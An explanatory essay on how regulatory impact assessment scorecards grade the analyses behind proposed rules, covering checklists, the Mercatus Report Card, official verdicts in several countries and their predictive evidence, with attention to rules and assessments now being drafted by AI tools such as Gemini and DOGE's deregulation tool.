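# Grading AI-drafted rules with regulatory impact assessment scorecards

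## Impact assessments and rules drafted by AI

A regulatory impact assessment (RIA) is a government document that sets out the problem a proposed rule addresses, the alternatives to the rule, and the expected costs and benefits. American agencies call it a regulatory impact analysis. Officials write it before the rule takes effect, so it contains mostly forecasts rather than measurements. Researchers and oversight bodies have long graded RIAs with scorecards, which are fixed lists of criteria with a scale for each. Language models now write some rules and can write the accompanying RIAs. Scorecards designed for the work of human officials could readily be applied to these drafts, but it is unclear how much a good score would prove about whether a draft is sound.

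### Who must write an RIA

The main American requirement comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), enforces it by reviewing federal agencies' draft rules before they are published. Independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission were exempt from this review until 2025, when President Trump extended it to them. OIRA's acting head, Clark (2025), restated for these agencies what the 1993 order requires in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*.

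OIRA first decides whether a planned action is "significant". An action qualifies if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or do material harm to a sector, to jobs, to health or to the environment. It also qualifies if it clashes with another agency's work, changes the budget of a benefit or loan programme, or raises novel legal or policy issues. OIRA reviews all significant actions and generally has up to 90 days to do so. Only the economic and material-harm tests trigger the full RIA. The agency must add a formal numerical analysis of uncertainty if the effect is above $1 billion.

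Executive Order 12866 treats repealing a rule as a regulatory action, just like making one, so it also covers repeals drafted by AI. The order does not require an RIA for a bill, however large its effects, because Congress is not an agency.

Other governments have close equivalents. The European Commission writes an impact assessment for proposals likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board gives an opinion on the draft assessment. British departments write impact assessments too, and in 2009 the government set up the Regulatory Policy Committee to examine them.

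### From problem to choice

An American RIA starts with the problem, usually a market failure: a cost that falls on outsiders, a firm with too much market power, or a buyer who knows less than the seller. Clark warns agencies against assuming that the failure exists or that one rule would fix it, and the order also has them ask whether an existing regulation caused the problem. He adds that if an agency can find no market failure but still reports positive net benefits (total monetised benefits minus total monetised costs), it may have left out costs, used poor data or assumed something implausible.

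The next step is the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. Every cost and benefit is a difference from that baseline. If half of all factories would have bought a safety device anyway, the assessment of a rule mandating the device counts only the costs and benefits at the other half.

The agency then sets out alternatives, including not regulating, and should quantify their effects where it can. Other alternatives may be stricter or looser versions of the same rule, or different combinations of its provisions. An RIA can change a decision at this step because the comparison sometimes reveals an option that nobody had proposed.

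Clark's list of costs and benefits extends well beyond compliance spending to include the government's own administrative costs, gains and losses to consumers, discomfort, and time lost from work or leisure. Agencies monetise effects (express them as sums of money) where they can and describe the rest in words. They show the sums year by year, then summarise them as annual averages at discount rates of 3% and 7%. To give later amounts less weight, the analyst divides an amount that arrives t years from now by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. Adding up the results gives the present value, PV, and the equivalent equal annual amount over n years is A = PV × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

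The choice of discount rate can determine whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a rule makes firms spend $400 million today on machine guards and prevents $50 million of injuries in each of the next ten years. At a 3% rate, the guards cost $46.9 million a year when spread over the ten years, so the benefits exceed the costs by about $3 million a year. At 7%, the guards cost $57 million a year, and the same rule has a net cost of about $7 million a year.

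Finally, the agency should choose the option with the highest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise, and it must show that the benefits justify the costs. OIRA can return a draft if its analysis is inadequate.

Clark lists the purposes of this work as including discovering which alternative would do the most good and establishing "a strong record for the policy choices in the action". An agency that has already made up its mind needs only the record, and a language model can quickly produce a well-organised written case for a given conclusion.

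### How far AI drafting has gone

Legislators were early users of AI for drafting. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how the California congressman Ted Lieu used ChatGPT to write a resolution about AI in 2023. Regulators have since gone further. In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use a tool from the start-up Vulcan Technologies to look for ways to cut regulation by a third.

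The Department of Transportation (DOT) had the most ambitious federal plan for drafting rules with AI. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that a presenter had told more than 100 DOT staff the previous month that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. These figures are promoters' estimates, not results. "We want good enough," Zerzan said, according to meeting notes. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

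Many of the staff who watched were unconvinced. They told ProPublica that writing a transport rule takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One expected the job to shrink to proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. DOT had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, which left fewer people to catch errors.

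Other federal tools are designed to remove rules. In July 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, prepared a presentation that later leaked to The Washington Post. DOGE's AI tool would review roughly 200,000 federal regulations, according to beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. The presentation estimated that agencies could delete 100,000 of them and gave agencies until September 1 to finish their own lists of rules to delete, which DOGE expected to take under four weeks, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*.

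The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received a tool of this kind, SweetREX, that summer. Documents described by FedScoop present elimination as "the default case". HUD's reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describes a spreadsheet with one row for each section of a regulation. Staff type their changes into yellow cells, and a language model adds them to the draft notices. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that can both pick regulations for repeal and draft the documents. By July 2026, concern was growing that agencies would find such decisions harder to explain and defend, according to Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

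Politico reported in August 2026 that AI-written bills were swamping the US House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory language. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (2026) lists the typical faults: wrong terms, incorrect citations, and definitions of "state" that cover only the fifty states, excluding the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a programme. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said that AI misses whether money should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant.

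The lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would on a fresh draft, according to a person who has advised the office on the technology and is cited in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has published a count of AI-drafted bills or of the hours they take. The office's workload was already climbing. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) told a House subcommittee that requests in the first 60 days of the new Congress had risen 72%, from 3,271 to 5,623. He did not attribute the rise to AI.

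It can be hard to establish whether a model helped write a bill at all. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* recounts how Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida seemed to confirm in a June 2026 post that Claude had at least edited a bill, then replaced the post with one saying that the chatbot had only summarised it. The same difficulty applies to a constitutional amendment that Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, plans to introduce on December 7, 2026. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) explains that the amendment would invalidate any state law in which AI had replaced human decision-making, but would let lawmakers use AI for research and analysis. Krell did not say how anyone would distinguish between these uses. The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then approval by voters.

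European governments use AI for narrower tasks. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes two British systems. Lex searches UK law and generates explanatory notes for government bills, and Parlex uses what members of Parliament have said in past debates to predict how they will react to a policy. Germany's statistical office is building a tool for the RIA itself. It finds the passages of a draft law that change compliance costs and predicts whether those costs are low or high. AI then estimates the low costs, and people estimate the high ones.

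The United Arab Emirates has the broadest plans. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* reports that the country intends to have AI draft new laws and review existing ones. The system, which the cabinet approved in April 2025, is supposed to track the effects of laws in real time, recommend updates and speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. However, the white paper puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law" and provides for human oversight, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out.

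### The rule, the RIA and the outcome

The term "AI-drafted rule" loosely covers both regulations or bills whose legal text came largely from a language model and those where people wrote the text and the model wrote the RIA. The difference matters because a rule's text, its RIA and its effects once in force can each be good or bad independently of the others.

Ballou's old office supplies an example. Suppose an agency wants a grant programme for every state and the District of Columbia, and its RIA counts the District's residents among the beneficiaries. The RIA may be clear, complete and well sourced. But if the draft text defines "state" as the fifty states, the District gets nothing, and someone who read only the RIA would not notice. Now suppose someone corrects the definition so that the text and the RIA agree, but few eligible people apply, although the RIA assumed most would. This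 forecasting error takes years to show.

A scorecard covers only the RIA. It can give credit for a careful account of the alternatives, but it does not compare that account with the legal text and cannot measure the rule's outcome. A polished document about a rule can even be produced before the rule itself is written. At the DOT demonstration, one employee recalled, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking but seemed to lack the actual wording for the Code of Federal Regulations.

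### The case for a scorecard

The argument for grading AI drafts this way starts with a shortage of qualified readers. According to Stan, the House office had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress. Burke reports that it was hiring fast while average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025. He describes a "training bottleneck" because the lawyers who know a field best must also train the recruits. AI produces text faster and faster while the supply of experts stays roughly fixed, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). At the agencies, a draft produced in 20 minutes would go through a review that can last 90 days.

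Reviewers in that position have to ration their attention. The House office already does this based on what clients ask for, and some drafts get only formatting and no legal review. Sorting by score would at least reflect some measure of quality. It would also take few resources, since a grader with general training can work through a fixed list of questions without being an expert on gas pipelines. An AI model could grade drafts as fast as other models write them.

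A scorecard can also be more public than official review. OIRA's deliberations stay inside the executive branch, and when they end, the public learns the dates and whether the rule changed, was withdrawn or went back to the agency. The publisher of a scorecard can print the criteria, the marks and the reasons, and anyone who disagrees can regrade the document. The questions stay the same across agencies and administrations, and whoever wrote the draft. A missing baseline is a defect in an RIA whether a person or Gemini wrote it, so the grader avoids the problem that Krell's amendment leaves open.

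Opponents of AI rulemaking would agree that readers are scarce but draw a different conclusion. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that checking every item in an AI-built record and looking for omissions would probably take longer than having experts build the record themselves. Public Citizen therefore opposes using current AI for impact analysis. If Skerry is right about the time, a quick first filter becomes more valuable, but it does none of that checking.

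Skerry also quotes a warning by Tara Aida about public comments on proposed rules. The law treats writing as a measurable proxy for thought, and language models have made writing easy. The warning also applies to RIAs. When economists had to spend months costing alternatives, the finished pages were some evidence that they had done the work, but a model can produce similar pages in minutes. A defender of scorecards therefore has to show that the criteria pick out good analysis even when the document took almost no effort to write. No published experiment is known to have used an RIA scorecard to train a model or select draft rules, so the evidence comes separately from the record of RIAs that people wrote and from tests of AI graders in other fields.

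## How a scorecard turns an impact assessment into a number

### Yes/no checklists

The simplest scorecard lists things an RIA should contain, and the grader marks each one as present or absent. The economist Robert Hahn and various co-authors applied this method to American RIAs, mostly for final rules on health, safety and the environment. They took their items, such as whether the RIA monetised any benefits, from the White House's instructions to agencies.

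In *Transparency in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Cecot and Hahn (2019) used a checklist to grade 50 analyses of significant rules issued between October 2015 and September 2018. Two reviewers graded 25 each. They first read the table of contents, abstract, executive summary and introduction, and answered some questions from those pages alone, such as whether the summary stated costs and benefits in monetary terms. For other questions, they searched for keywords like "non-monetized" or counted references to peer-reviewed journals. The reviewers then checked each other's answers, and Cecot or Hahn settled any disagreement.

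Of the 37 analyses from executive agencies, 97% monetised some benefits and 97% monetised some costs. This is close to automatic, because Cecot and Hahn had picked analyses that monetised at least some of both. Only about 22% of those agencies' significant rules had such an analysis. The other items are more informative. Three quarters of the executive summaries set out the costs and benefits, but only 46% of the analyses had a summary that mentioned how the analysis related to the agency's decision. Monetised benefits exceeded monetised costs 92% of the time.

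Cecot and Hahn acknowledge that a checklist cannot show whether an estimate is sound. A "no" can also be ambiguous, because if an analysis names no outside firm, the agency may have hired none or may have hired one and not disclosed it. The White House budget office proposed its own scorecard in 2008. *Comments on Section E of Draft 2008 Report to Congress*, a response to the proposal, called the questions reasonably objective but agreed that they could not reveal the quality of the answers. It recommended concentrating on a few important questions rather than adding more.

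### The Regulatory Report Card

Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, wanted more depth than a checklist offers without the work of a case study for every rule. The Regulatory Review's *A New Measure of the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* presents their Regulatory Report Card as a middle course. Graders score how well an RIA covers each topic on a scale from 0 to 5.

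The first version had 12 criteria and a maximum of 60 points. After 2012 the project cut the list to six criteria, worth 30 points in total. Ellig (2016), in *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, defines them roughly as follows:

- Problem: how well the RIA demonstrates a market failure or other systemic problem and traces it to its cause.
- Alternatives: how broad a range of options the RIA considers, and how well it assesses their likely results.
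- Benefits: how well the RIA identifies the desired outcomes and demonstrates that the rule will achieve them.
- Costs: how well the RIA assesses what the rule will cost.
- Use of the analysis: how well the agency explains what part the analysis played in its decisions.
- Net benefits: how well the agency shows that it knew the net benefits of each option, and explains its choice.

A 0 means little or no relevant content, and a 1 means a perfunctory statement. An RIA earns a 2 for some relevant discussion with some documentation, and a 3 for reasonably thorough analysis of some aspects. A 4 requires reasonably thorough analysis of most aspects or at least one example of best practice. A 5 requires complete analysis of almost every aspect and an example of best practice.

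The first four criteria are broad, so graders break each into sub-questions, score those from 0 to 5 and take the average. For the criterion on the problem, they check whether the RIA identifies a problem, offers a testable theory of its cause, supports the theory with evidence, sets a baseline and assesses the uncertainty. Ellig gives a 2011 Justice Department proposal to reduce rape in prisons as an example of a gap between these steps. The RIA documented a terrible problem and put a large monetary value on it. For the remedy, however, the department relied on an advisory commission's report, which described individual assaults and asserted that certain practices would have prevented them, but gave little or no evidence that prisons using those practices had fewer assaults. An RIA like this can score well for identifying the problem and poorly for evidence about its cause.

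Graders work from the whole public record of a proposed rule: the preamble, the RIA and any technical documents. They grade the analysis at the proposal stage because it can still affect the decision then. They do not judge the underlying science or the merits of the rule.

The two criteria on use are scored from what the agency claims, since graders cannot observe how officials decided. Ellig considers the objection that agencies will claim to have used an RIA simply to help sell the rule. He replies that most agencies made no such claim, perhaps because a court can examine an analysis that an agency says it relied on. That is a fair defence of the scores he collected, but it depends on officials' reluctance to make the claim, and a language model told to explain how the analysis shaped the rule would readily make it.

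### How far human graders agree

Because the scores depend on judgement, Mercatus trained its graders by having them score several of the same proposed rules, compare results and discuss major differences until everyone understood the standard. Written guidelines described the practices that would justify each score. Two graders then scored each rule and discussed their differences until they agreed. More than 20 people took part over six years. The graders were at first senior scholars and graduate students, and later economics professors from other universities.

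The Mercatus Center's *Appendix* on reliability gives the scores from before those discussions, for 111 rules on the original 12 criteria. The two scores were identical in 39% of the 1,332 pairs, one point apart in another 39%, two points apart in 15%, and further apart in the remaining 7%.

Some agreement would occur by chance, so the centre also reports Cohen's kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. One version, which gives partial credit for near misses, is κ = 1 − D/E, where D is the average gap between the two graders' scores and E is the average gap expected if each grader had given the same mix of scores at random. The centre's table of score pairs gives D = 0.92 points and E = 1.68, so κ = 0.45, which matches the published figure. The centre calls this moderate agreement. If only identical scores count, the same table gives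 κ = 0.26.

Kappa rose to 1 after discussion, but the procedure guarantees that result because the graders kept talking until they agreed. It would be more useful to know whether a second pair of graders, starting afresh, would settle on the same scores.

Agreement also varied by criterion. No two graders differed by more than two points on alternatives or on benefit-cost analysis, both of which have sub-questions. About one pair in eight differed by three points or more on the agency's use of the analysis and its awareness of net benefits, which together make up a third of the 30-point total.

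If graders' disagreements on the six criteria are unrelated and about as large as in the centre's table, two graders working alone will typically end up about three points apart out of 30, and further apart if one is generally stricter. Discussion probably removes some of this disagreement, but it would be unwise to rank one draft above another because of a point or two.

### What the Report Card found

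Ellig reports scores for 130 rules that American executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. These were all of the period's economically significant "prescriptive" rules (rules that require or forbid something), and less than 1% of the 14,795 rules proposed. The average scores were 2.2 for the problem, 2.7 for alternatives, 3.2 for benefits, 2.6 for costs, 2.3 for use of the analysis and 2.4 for net benefits, for a total of 15.4 out of 30.

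Scores on the sub-questions show where agencies lost points. Agencies described the problem reasonably thoroughly for 42% of the rules, but gave a coherent theory of its cause for 24% and significant evidence for that theory for only 13%. They did well at naming some alternatives for 70% of the rules, but considered a wide range of them for 19%. They gave reasonably complete estimates of compliance spending for 56% of the rules, but a thorough analysis of the costs that arise when people change their behaviour in response for only 12%.

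According to Ellig, earlier checklists gave more favourable results, finding that 70% to 80% of RIAs described a market failure or another problem that motivated the rule. Both results can be true because a paragraph asserting a market failure is enough for a "yes" on a checklist but earns perhaps a 1 on the Report Card. The two methods also give different results on whether agencies handle costs or benefits better. Although checklists show more RIAs monetising costs than benefits, costs score 0.58 points lower than benefits on the Report Card, because most RIAs estimated some costs but left out entire categories.

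Scores also varied widely within agencies. On the four analysis criteria, worth 20 points, rules from the Department of Health and Human Services scored from 2 to 14. The Interior Department reused the same RIA every year for its limits on hunting migratory birds, but the RIA's score still changed slightly. Ellig attributes this to the data becoming less reliable with age.

A joint 2009 proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation on greenhouse gases and fuel economy was one of the strongest performers, earning 18 of the 20 points for analysis in *Assessing the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* (Ellig and Morrall, 2010). Ellig and Morrall praise the agencies for admitting a puzzle in their own case for the rule. Fuel-efficient cars appeared to save buyers more than they cost, yet people were not buying as many as that would suggest.

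The average depends heavily on which rules are in the sample. Ellig and Morrall's average for 2008 and 2009 was 27 out of 60, but their sample included "budget" rules, which set out how the government spends or collects money. Budget rules averaged 17 points in 2008 and 20 in 2009, compared with 32 to 34 for other rules. The project stopped grading budget rules after 2009.

In *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations*, Dooling and Hickman (2025) explain how they will adapt the method to tax rules that the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service published between January 2016 and June 2023. They do not report any scores yet. A 2018 agreement subjected significant tax rules to OIRA review and required RIAs for them, and a 2023 agreement ended the review. Dooling and Hickman want to see whether the quality of analysis changed between the two agreements.

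Dooling and Hickman plan to use the analysis criteria and leave out those on openness and use. They also expect to give the problem criterion a single score without its sub-questions. A tax rule that merely clarifies what counts as income has no market failure to prove, so the sub-questions would lower its score unreasonably. The change is sensible, but a tax rule's 3 on that criterion will not be directly comparable with a pollution rule's 3. Dooling and Hickman add that the reasoning may apply beyond tax, because any attempt to grade quality relies on criteria that contain value judgements.

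### Official verdicts

Government oversight bodies usually issue a verdict instead of a total score. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee rates three parts of an assessment: the rationale, the identification of options (including the effects on small firms) and the justification for the preferred way forward. If any part is inadequate, the whole assessment is rated red, meaning "not fit for purpose"; otherwise it is rated green.

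The committee also grades the monitoring plan and the "regulatory scorecard" from "good" to "very weak", but neither grade affects the colour. In this British usage, a regulatory scorecard is the part of the assessment where the department sets out the expected impacts, not a tool for grading the assessment.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since a new framework took effect in 2023. On first submission, 70% were rated green. Most of the rest received a private warning, called an initial review notice, and a chance to revise. After revisions, 95% were green and six assessments were red. Yet the committee judged 20% of the regulatory scorecards, or about 24, weak or very weak, which it defines as giving inadequate support for decisions. Even if all six red assessments were among them, about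 18 passed with a poor account of the rule's impacts.

The three tests can be strict. In February 2026, the Regulatory Policy Committee gave a red rating to the impact assessment for a new energy standard for buildings in England, which had an estimated net cost to business of £52.5 million a year and a net social value of £874 million. The committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) credits the department with a rigorous assessment of its preferred option, but finds the assessment unfit overall because the comparison with other viable packages and the treatment of exemptions for small firms were insufficient. On a scorecard that adds up points, the rigorous part would have offset some of the weakness.

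The tests have changed. Before September 2023, a British assessment could fail on its estimate of the direct cost to business or on its treatment of small firms, while the rationale and the options received only an advisory grade. The same document could therefore have passed under one framework and failed under the other. Both frameworks were in use in 2024–25, when 43 of 77 submissions were impact assessments under the old rules and 27 came under the new ones, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025).

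The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gives opinions that are positive, positive with reservations or negative. Departments can revise a draft and resubmit it for a second opinion, such as the Board's *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation*, which is positive with reservations. The Board's *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation* falls outside this scale, with the label "Not qualified" and a note that substantial improvements are needed.

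The Regulatory Scrutiny Board examined 50 impact assessments in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. It also keeps numerical scores that underlie its verdicts. Its *Annual Report 2025*, published in April 2026, charts the average quality of assessments at first and second submission and breaks down the first submissions by component.

New Zealand's panels choose between "meets", "partially meets" and "does not meet". The Ministry for Regulation's *Meeting Cabinet’s impact analysis requirements* counts 105 regulatory impact statements, the local name for RIAs, between April and September 2025. Of these, 41 met the standard, 61 partially met it and three did not. "Partially meets" is a pass: the panel found deficiencies but thought ministers could still make an informed decision. RNZ (2025) reported that the share with the top rating had already fallen from 50% in 2023 to about 41%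 in 2024. Ministers also took nine proposals to Cabinet without the required statement, and the ratings don't reflect these omissions because panels had no document to rate.

From July 2026, "regulatory analysis summaries" were due to replace the statements for new legislation, according to NBR's *Government issues advice to its agencies over good regulation* (2026). Ratings from before and after the change may therefore not be comparable.

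Pass rates are not comparable between countries either. New Zealand passed 97% of its statements and Britain 95% of its assessments after revision. The Swedish Better Regulation Council found only 41% of assessments acceptable in 2025, down from around 60% in recent years (*Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise*, 2026). Swedish officials may write worse assessments, but the council may also apply a stricter standard or see drafts at a different stage.

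### A worked example: the warehouse rule

Suppose an agency has a language model draft both a rule that relaxes air-pollution monitoring at warehouses and the rule's regulatory impact assessment (RIA). The rule saves warehouse owners $150 million a year. With less monitoring, owners let emissions rise, which causes $120 million a year in harm to nearby residents' health. The RIA does not estimate that harm, so it reports net benefits of $150 million a year when the true figure is $30 million.

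Two trained graders apply the six Report Card criteria and agree on these scores:

| Criterion | Score (0–5) | What the graders find |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 2 | Figures on what monitoring costs owners, but no evidence that the current rule is stricter than necessary |
| Alternatives | 2 | Two other monitoring schedules, with brief notes on each |
| Benefits | 3 | A careful estimate of owners' savings, with little on its uncertainty |
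| Costs | 2 | A full count of the agency's administrative costs, which are close to zero, and no estimate of harm to health |
| Use of the analysis | 2 | A statement that the savings influenced the choice, with little explanation |
| Net benefits | 3 | A comparison of net benefits across the options, all of them missing the harm to health |
| Total | 14 out of 30 | |

The total of 14 is slightly below the 15.4 average for RIAs that officials wrote from 2008 to 2013. The difference is well within the range of grader disagreement, so the score doesn't set this draft apart from those RIAs.

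A yes/no checklist would give the RIA a higher score, because the RIA states a problem, lists alternatives and monetises some benefits and some costs, and its monetised benefits exceed its monetised costs. Under the British system, the thin rationale and short list of options could well earn a red rating. But the missing $120 million would count against the RIA mainly on the regulatory scorecard, which cannot turn an assessment red.

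### What adding up loses

The most important omission in the warehouse RIA, the harm to residents, barely affects the total score. Its effect is first diluted within the costs criterion. Ellig reports results for five aspects of costs: spending, effects on prices, changes in behaviour, uncertainty, and who bears the costs. The harm to residents belongs under changes in behaviour, because it arises when owners respond to the looser rule. Suppose the graders give the RIA 4, 2, 0, 2 and 2 on these aspects. The average is 2, which means "some relevant discussion", even though the RIA scored 0 on the aspect that covers all the harm.

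The second loss comes from giving every criterion the same weight. If the agency commissioned a first-rate study of the health effects, the 0 could become a 5. The average for costs would rise to 3 and, if nothing else changed, the total would rise from 14 to 15. Adding a few more monitoring schedules to the alternatives could also raise the total by one point, so anyone trying to improve the score at the lowest cost would do that instead. But the minister would learn from the study that the rule's net benefits are a fifth of what the RIA reports, and might learn nothing useful from the extra schedules.

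Equal weights also allow high scores on some criteria to hide a complete failure on another. An RIA that scores 3, 3, 3, 0, 2 and 3 also totals 14, even though it has no relevant content on costs. Each step on the scale is worth one point, although moving from 0 to 1 takes a perfunctory sentence and moving from 4 to 5 may take months of work.

The choice of criteria also affects how the score is weighted. In the original 60-point version, 10 of the 40 points for analysis and openness came from two of the easier criteria, whether a reader could find the documents online and whether the text was clear. Online access was worth as many points as demonstrating the problem, and its average score in 2009 was 4.06 out of 5, far above any other criterion. The later version dropped openness, so a well-presented but shallow RIA lost some of its advantage.

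Under Britain's rule, one failure fails the whole assessment, so a strong section cannot make up for a weak one, at least among the three parts that count. However, the rule cannot be used to rank the assessments that pass. Mercatus reduces the information lost in the total by also publishing the score for each criterion and the graders' notes. A reader of those notes would learn that the warehouse RIA has no estimate of harm to health, but an official sorting hundreds of drafts by their totals would not. Giving costs a larger weight would help with this draft but might mislead with the next. Choosing weights on a firmer basis would require evidence about which criteria are associated with rules that turn out well.

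## What a high score predicts about the rule

A scorecard can validate a rule only if rules with high-scoring RIAs turn out better in some verifiable way. Researchers have looked for such a difference in how agencies explain their decisions, in court rulings and in net benefits. Others have compared the forecasts in RIAs with what later happened, though without grading the RIAs. All of this evidence comes from human-written documents.

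### Whether agencies use the analysis

An RIA can improve a rule only if officials act on it. For 77 of the 130 proposed rules in the Report Card (59%), Ellig found no explanation of how any part of the analysis had affected the agency's decisions. Agencies gave a reasonably thorough explanation for 29 rules.

Agencies with better analyses were more likely to say that they had used them. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) covers 126 rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later finalised. The 53 rules for which agencies explained how they had used the analysis averaged 11.66 out of 20 on the four analysis criteria, and the other 73 averaged 9.95. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that agencies use good analysis. The same graders scored the analysis and the explanation from the same documents, so a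 well-written record could have raised both scores.

The law behind a rule can also affect both the quality of the analysis and how well the agency explains its use. The Energy Department's efficiency standards averaged 12.9 for analysis, against 10.4 for other rules, and were more likely to include an explanation of how the department had used the analysis. Their statute requires the department to weigh seven factors, including savings in operating costs and the effect on manufacturers, so it has to analyze these factors and discuss the results. National air quality standards scored even higher for analysis, at 13.5, yet the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained its use of the analysis less thoroughly than other agencies did. The Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to consider compliance costs when it sets these standards.

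Agencies' scores for explaining how they used the analysis also varied with politics. Under President Bush, the more conservative agencies averaged 2.2 out of 5 and the more liberal ones 2.5. Under President Obama, the conservative agencies averaged 2.6 and the liberal ones 1.9. Ellig infers that administrations demand less explanation from agencies that share their politics. If so, the score for use partly measures how hard the White House pressed for an explanation.

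Ellig (2015), in *Comprehensive Regulatory Impact Analysis*, told a Senate committee that analyses might affect decisions more often than agencies document. Their use appears to be uneven in Europe too. Ellig and Fike (2013), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, cite a review of 31 European Union and British assessments, which found that officials had used about half of them in a "perfunctory" way and about 40% to improve their understanding of a rule's consequences.

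### Survival in court

People who object to an American rule can ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary or capricious", and the agency may use the RIA in its defence. Ellig had earlier interviewed 25 senior officials, 15 of them economists. They generally thought a good analysis helped an agency win, but most said it had little effect on whether anyone sued.

Carrigan and colleagues tested the first of these beliefs on their 126 rules. They counted a rule as overturned if a court had invalidated any section of the Code of Federal Regulations that the rule added or changed. Courts overturned 23 of the rules, or 18%. The researchers then estimated how the chance of being overturned varied with the quality of the RIA, controlling for factors such as the number of public comments, legal deadlines and the agency's political leaning.

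Across all the rules, they found no statistically significant link between quality and survival. They then let the effect of quality depend on whether the agency had explained its use of the RIA. Leaving out the other variables, their model is:

P(overturned) = Φ(a + bQ + cE + dQE)

Q is the analysis score out of 20, and E is 1 if the agency explained its use of the RIA and 0 if it did not. The function Φ converts the sum into a probability. The estimate of b was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so quality made no detectable difference when the agency gave no explanation. But d was negative. When the agency did explain its use of the RIA, each extra point of quality was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance that a court would overturn the rule. An increase of one standard deviation (2.84 points, a typical difference between rules) was associated with a 10.5 percentage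 point lower chance.

An explanation can also increase the risk, apparently because it prompts judges to read the RIA. The increase was statistically clear only for RIAs that scored 5 or less, about two standard deviations below the average.

This is the best evidence that a score predicts anything outside the document, but it rests on few cases. If courts overturned the 53 explained rules at the average rate, they overturned only about ten. The full model has around 20 other variables, which is a lot for 23 overturned rules, although the results were similar without them. The analysis also puts rules that nobody challenged in the same category as rules that a court upheld.

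Surviving in court is also a limited measure of a rule's merit. Judges ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave adequate reasons, and they often defer to it on complex science, so a rule can survive and still do little good. Courts may be stricter than a scorecard about omissions, though. Carrigan and colleagues cite a review of 38 appeals court decisions, which found that judges generally check whether an analysis leaves out whole categories of costs or benefits. An omission like the one in the warehouse RIA barely affects the score but could lose the agency the case.

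### Forecasts and results

*Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) distinguishes content tests, which grade the document, from outcome tests, which compare its predictions with what happened. The Report Card and the yes/no checklists are content tests.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared the predicted direct costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with estimates that researchers had made after each rule took effect. The predictions were too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

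Many of the cost overestimates came from predicting larger cuts in pollution than the rule achieved. If only half as many factories install a filter as the agency expected, both the total cost and the benefits are lower than predicted. The agency may still have been right about which was larger. The EPA and the workplace safety agency underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. For rules that used economic incentives, agencies consistently overestimated that cost. New technology also made compliance cheaper than expected, and some agencies had deliberately estimated the highest plausible cost.

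Agencies can miss costs as well. Harrington and colleagues describe earlier work by Fraas and Lutter on five waste rules. For three of them, the EPA had left out the cost of handling items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, partly because it was unsure whether the rules covered them. It later decided they were covered. A subsequent rule exempted these items, saving an estimated $200 million.

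The 25 rules are not a random sample, since the researchers could use only rules that somebody had already gone back to study. The comparison also covers direct costs in much more depth than benefits. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA rules to find out why predicted and actual costs differed.

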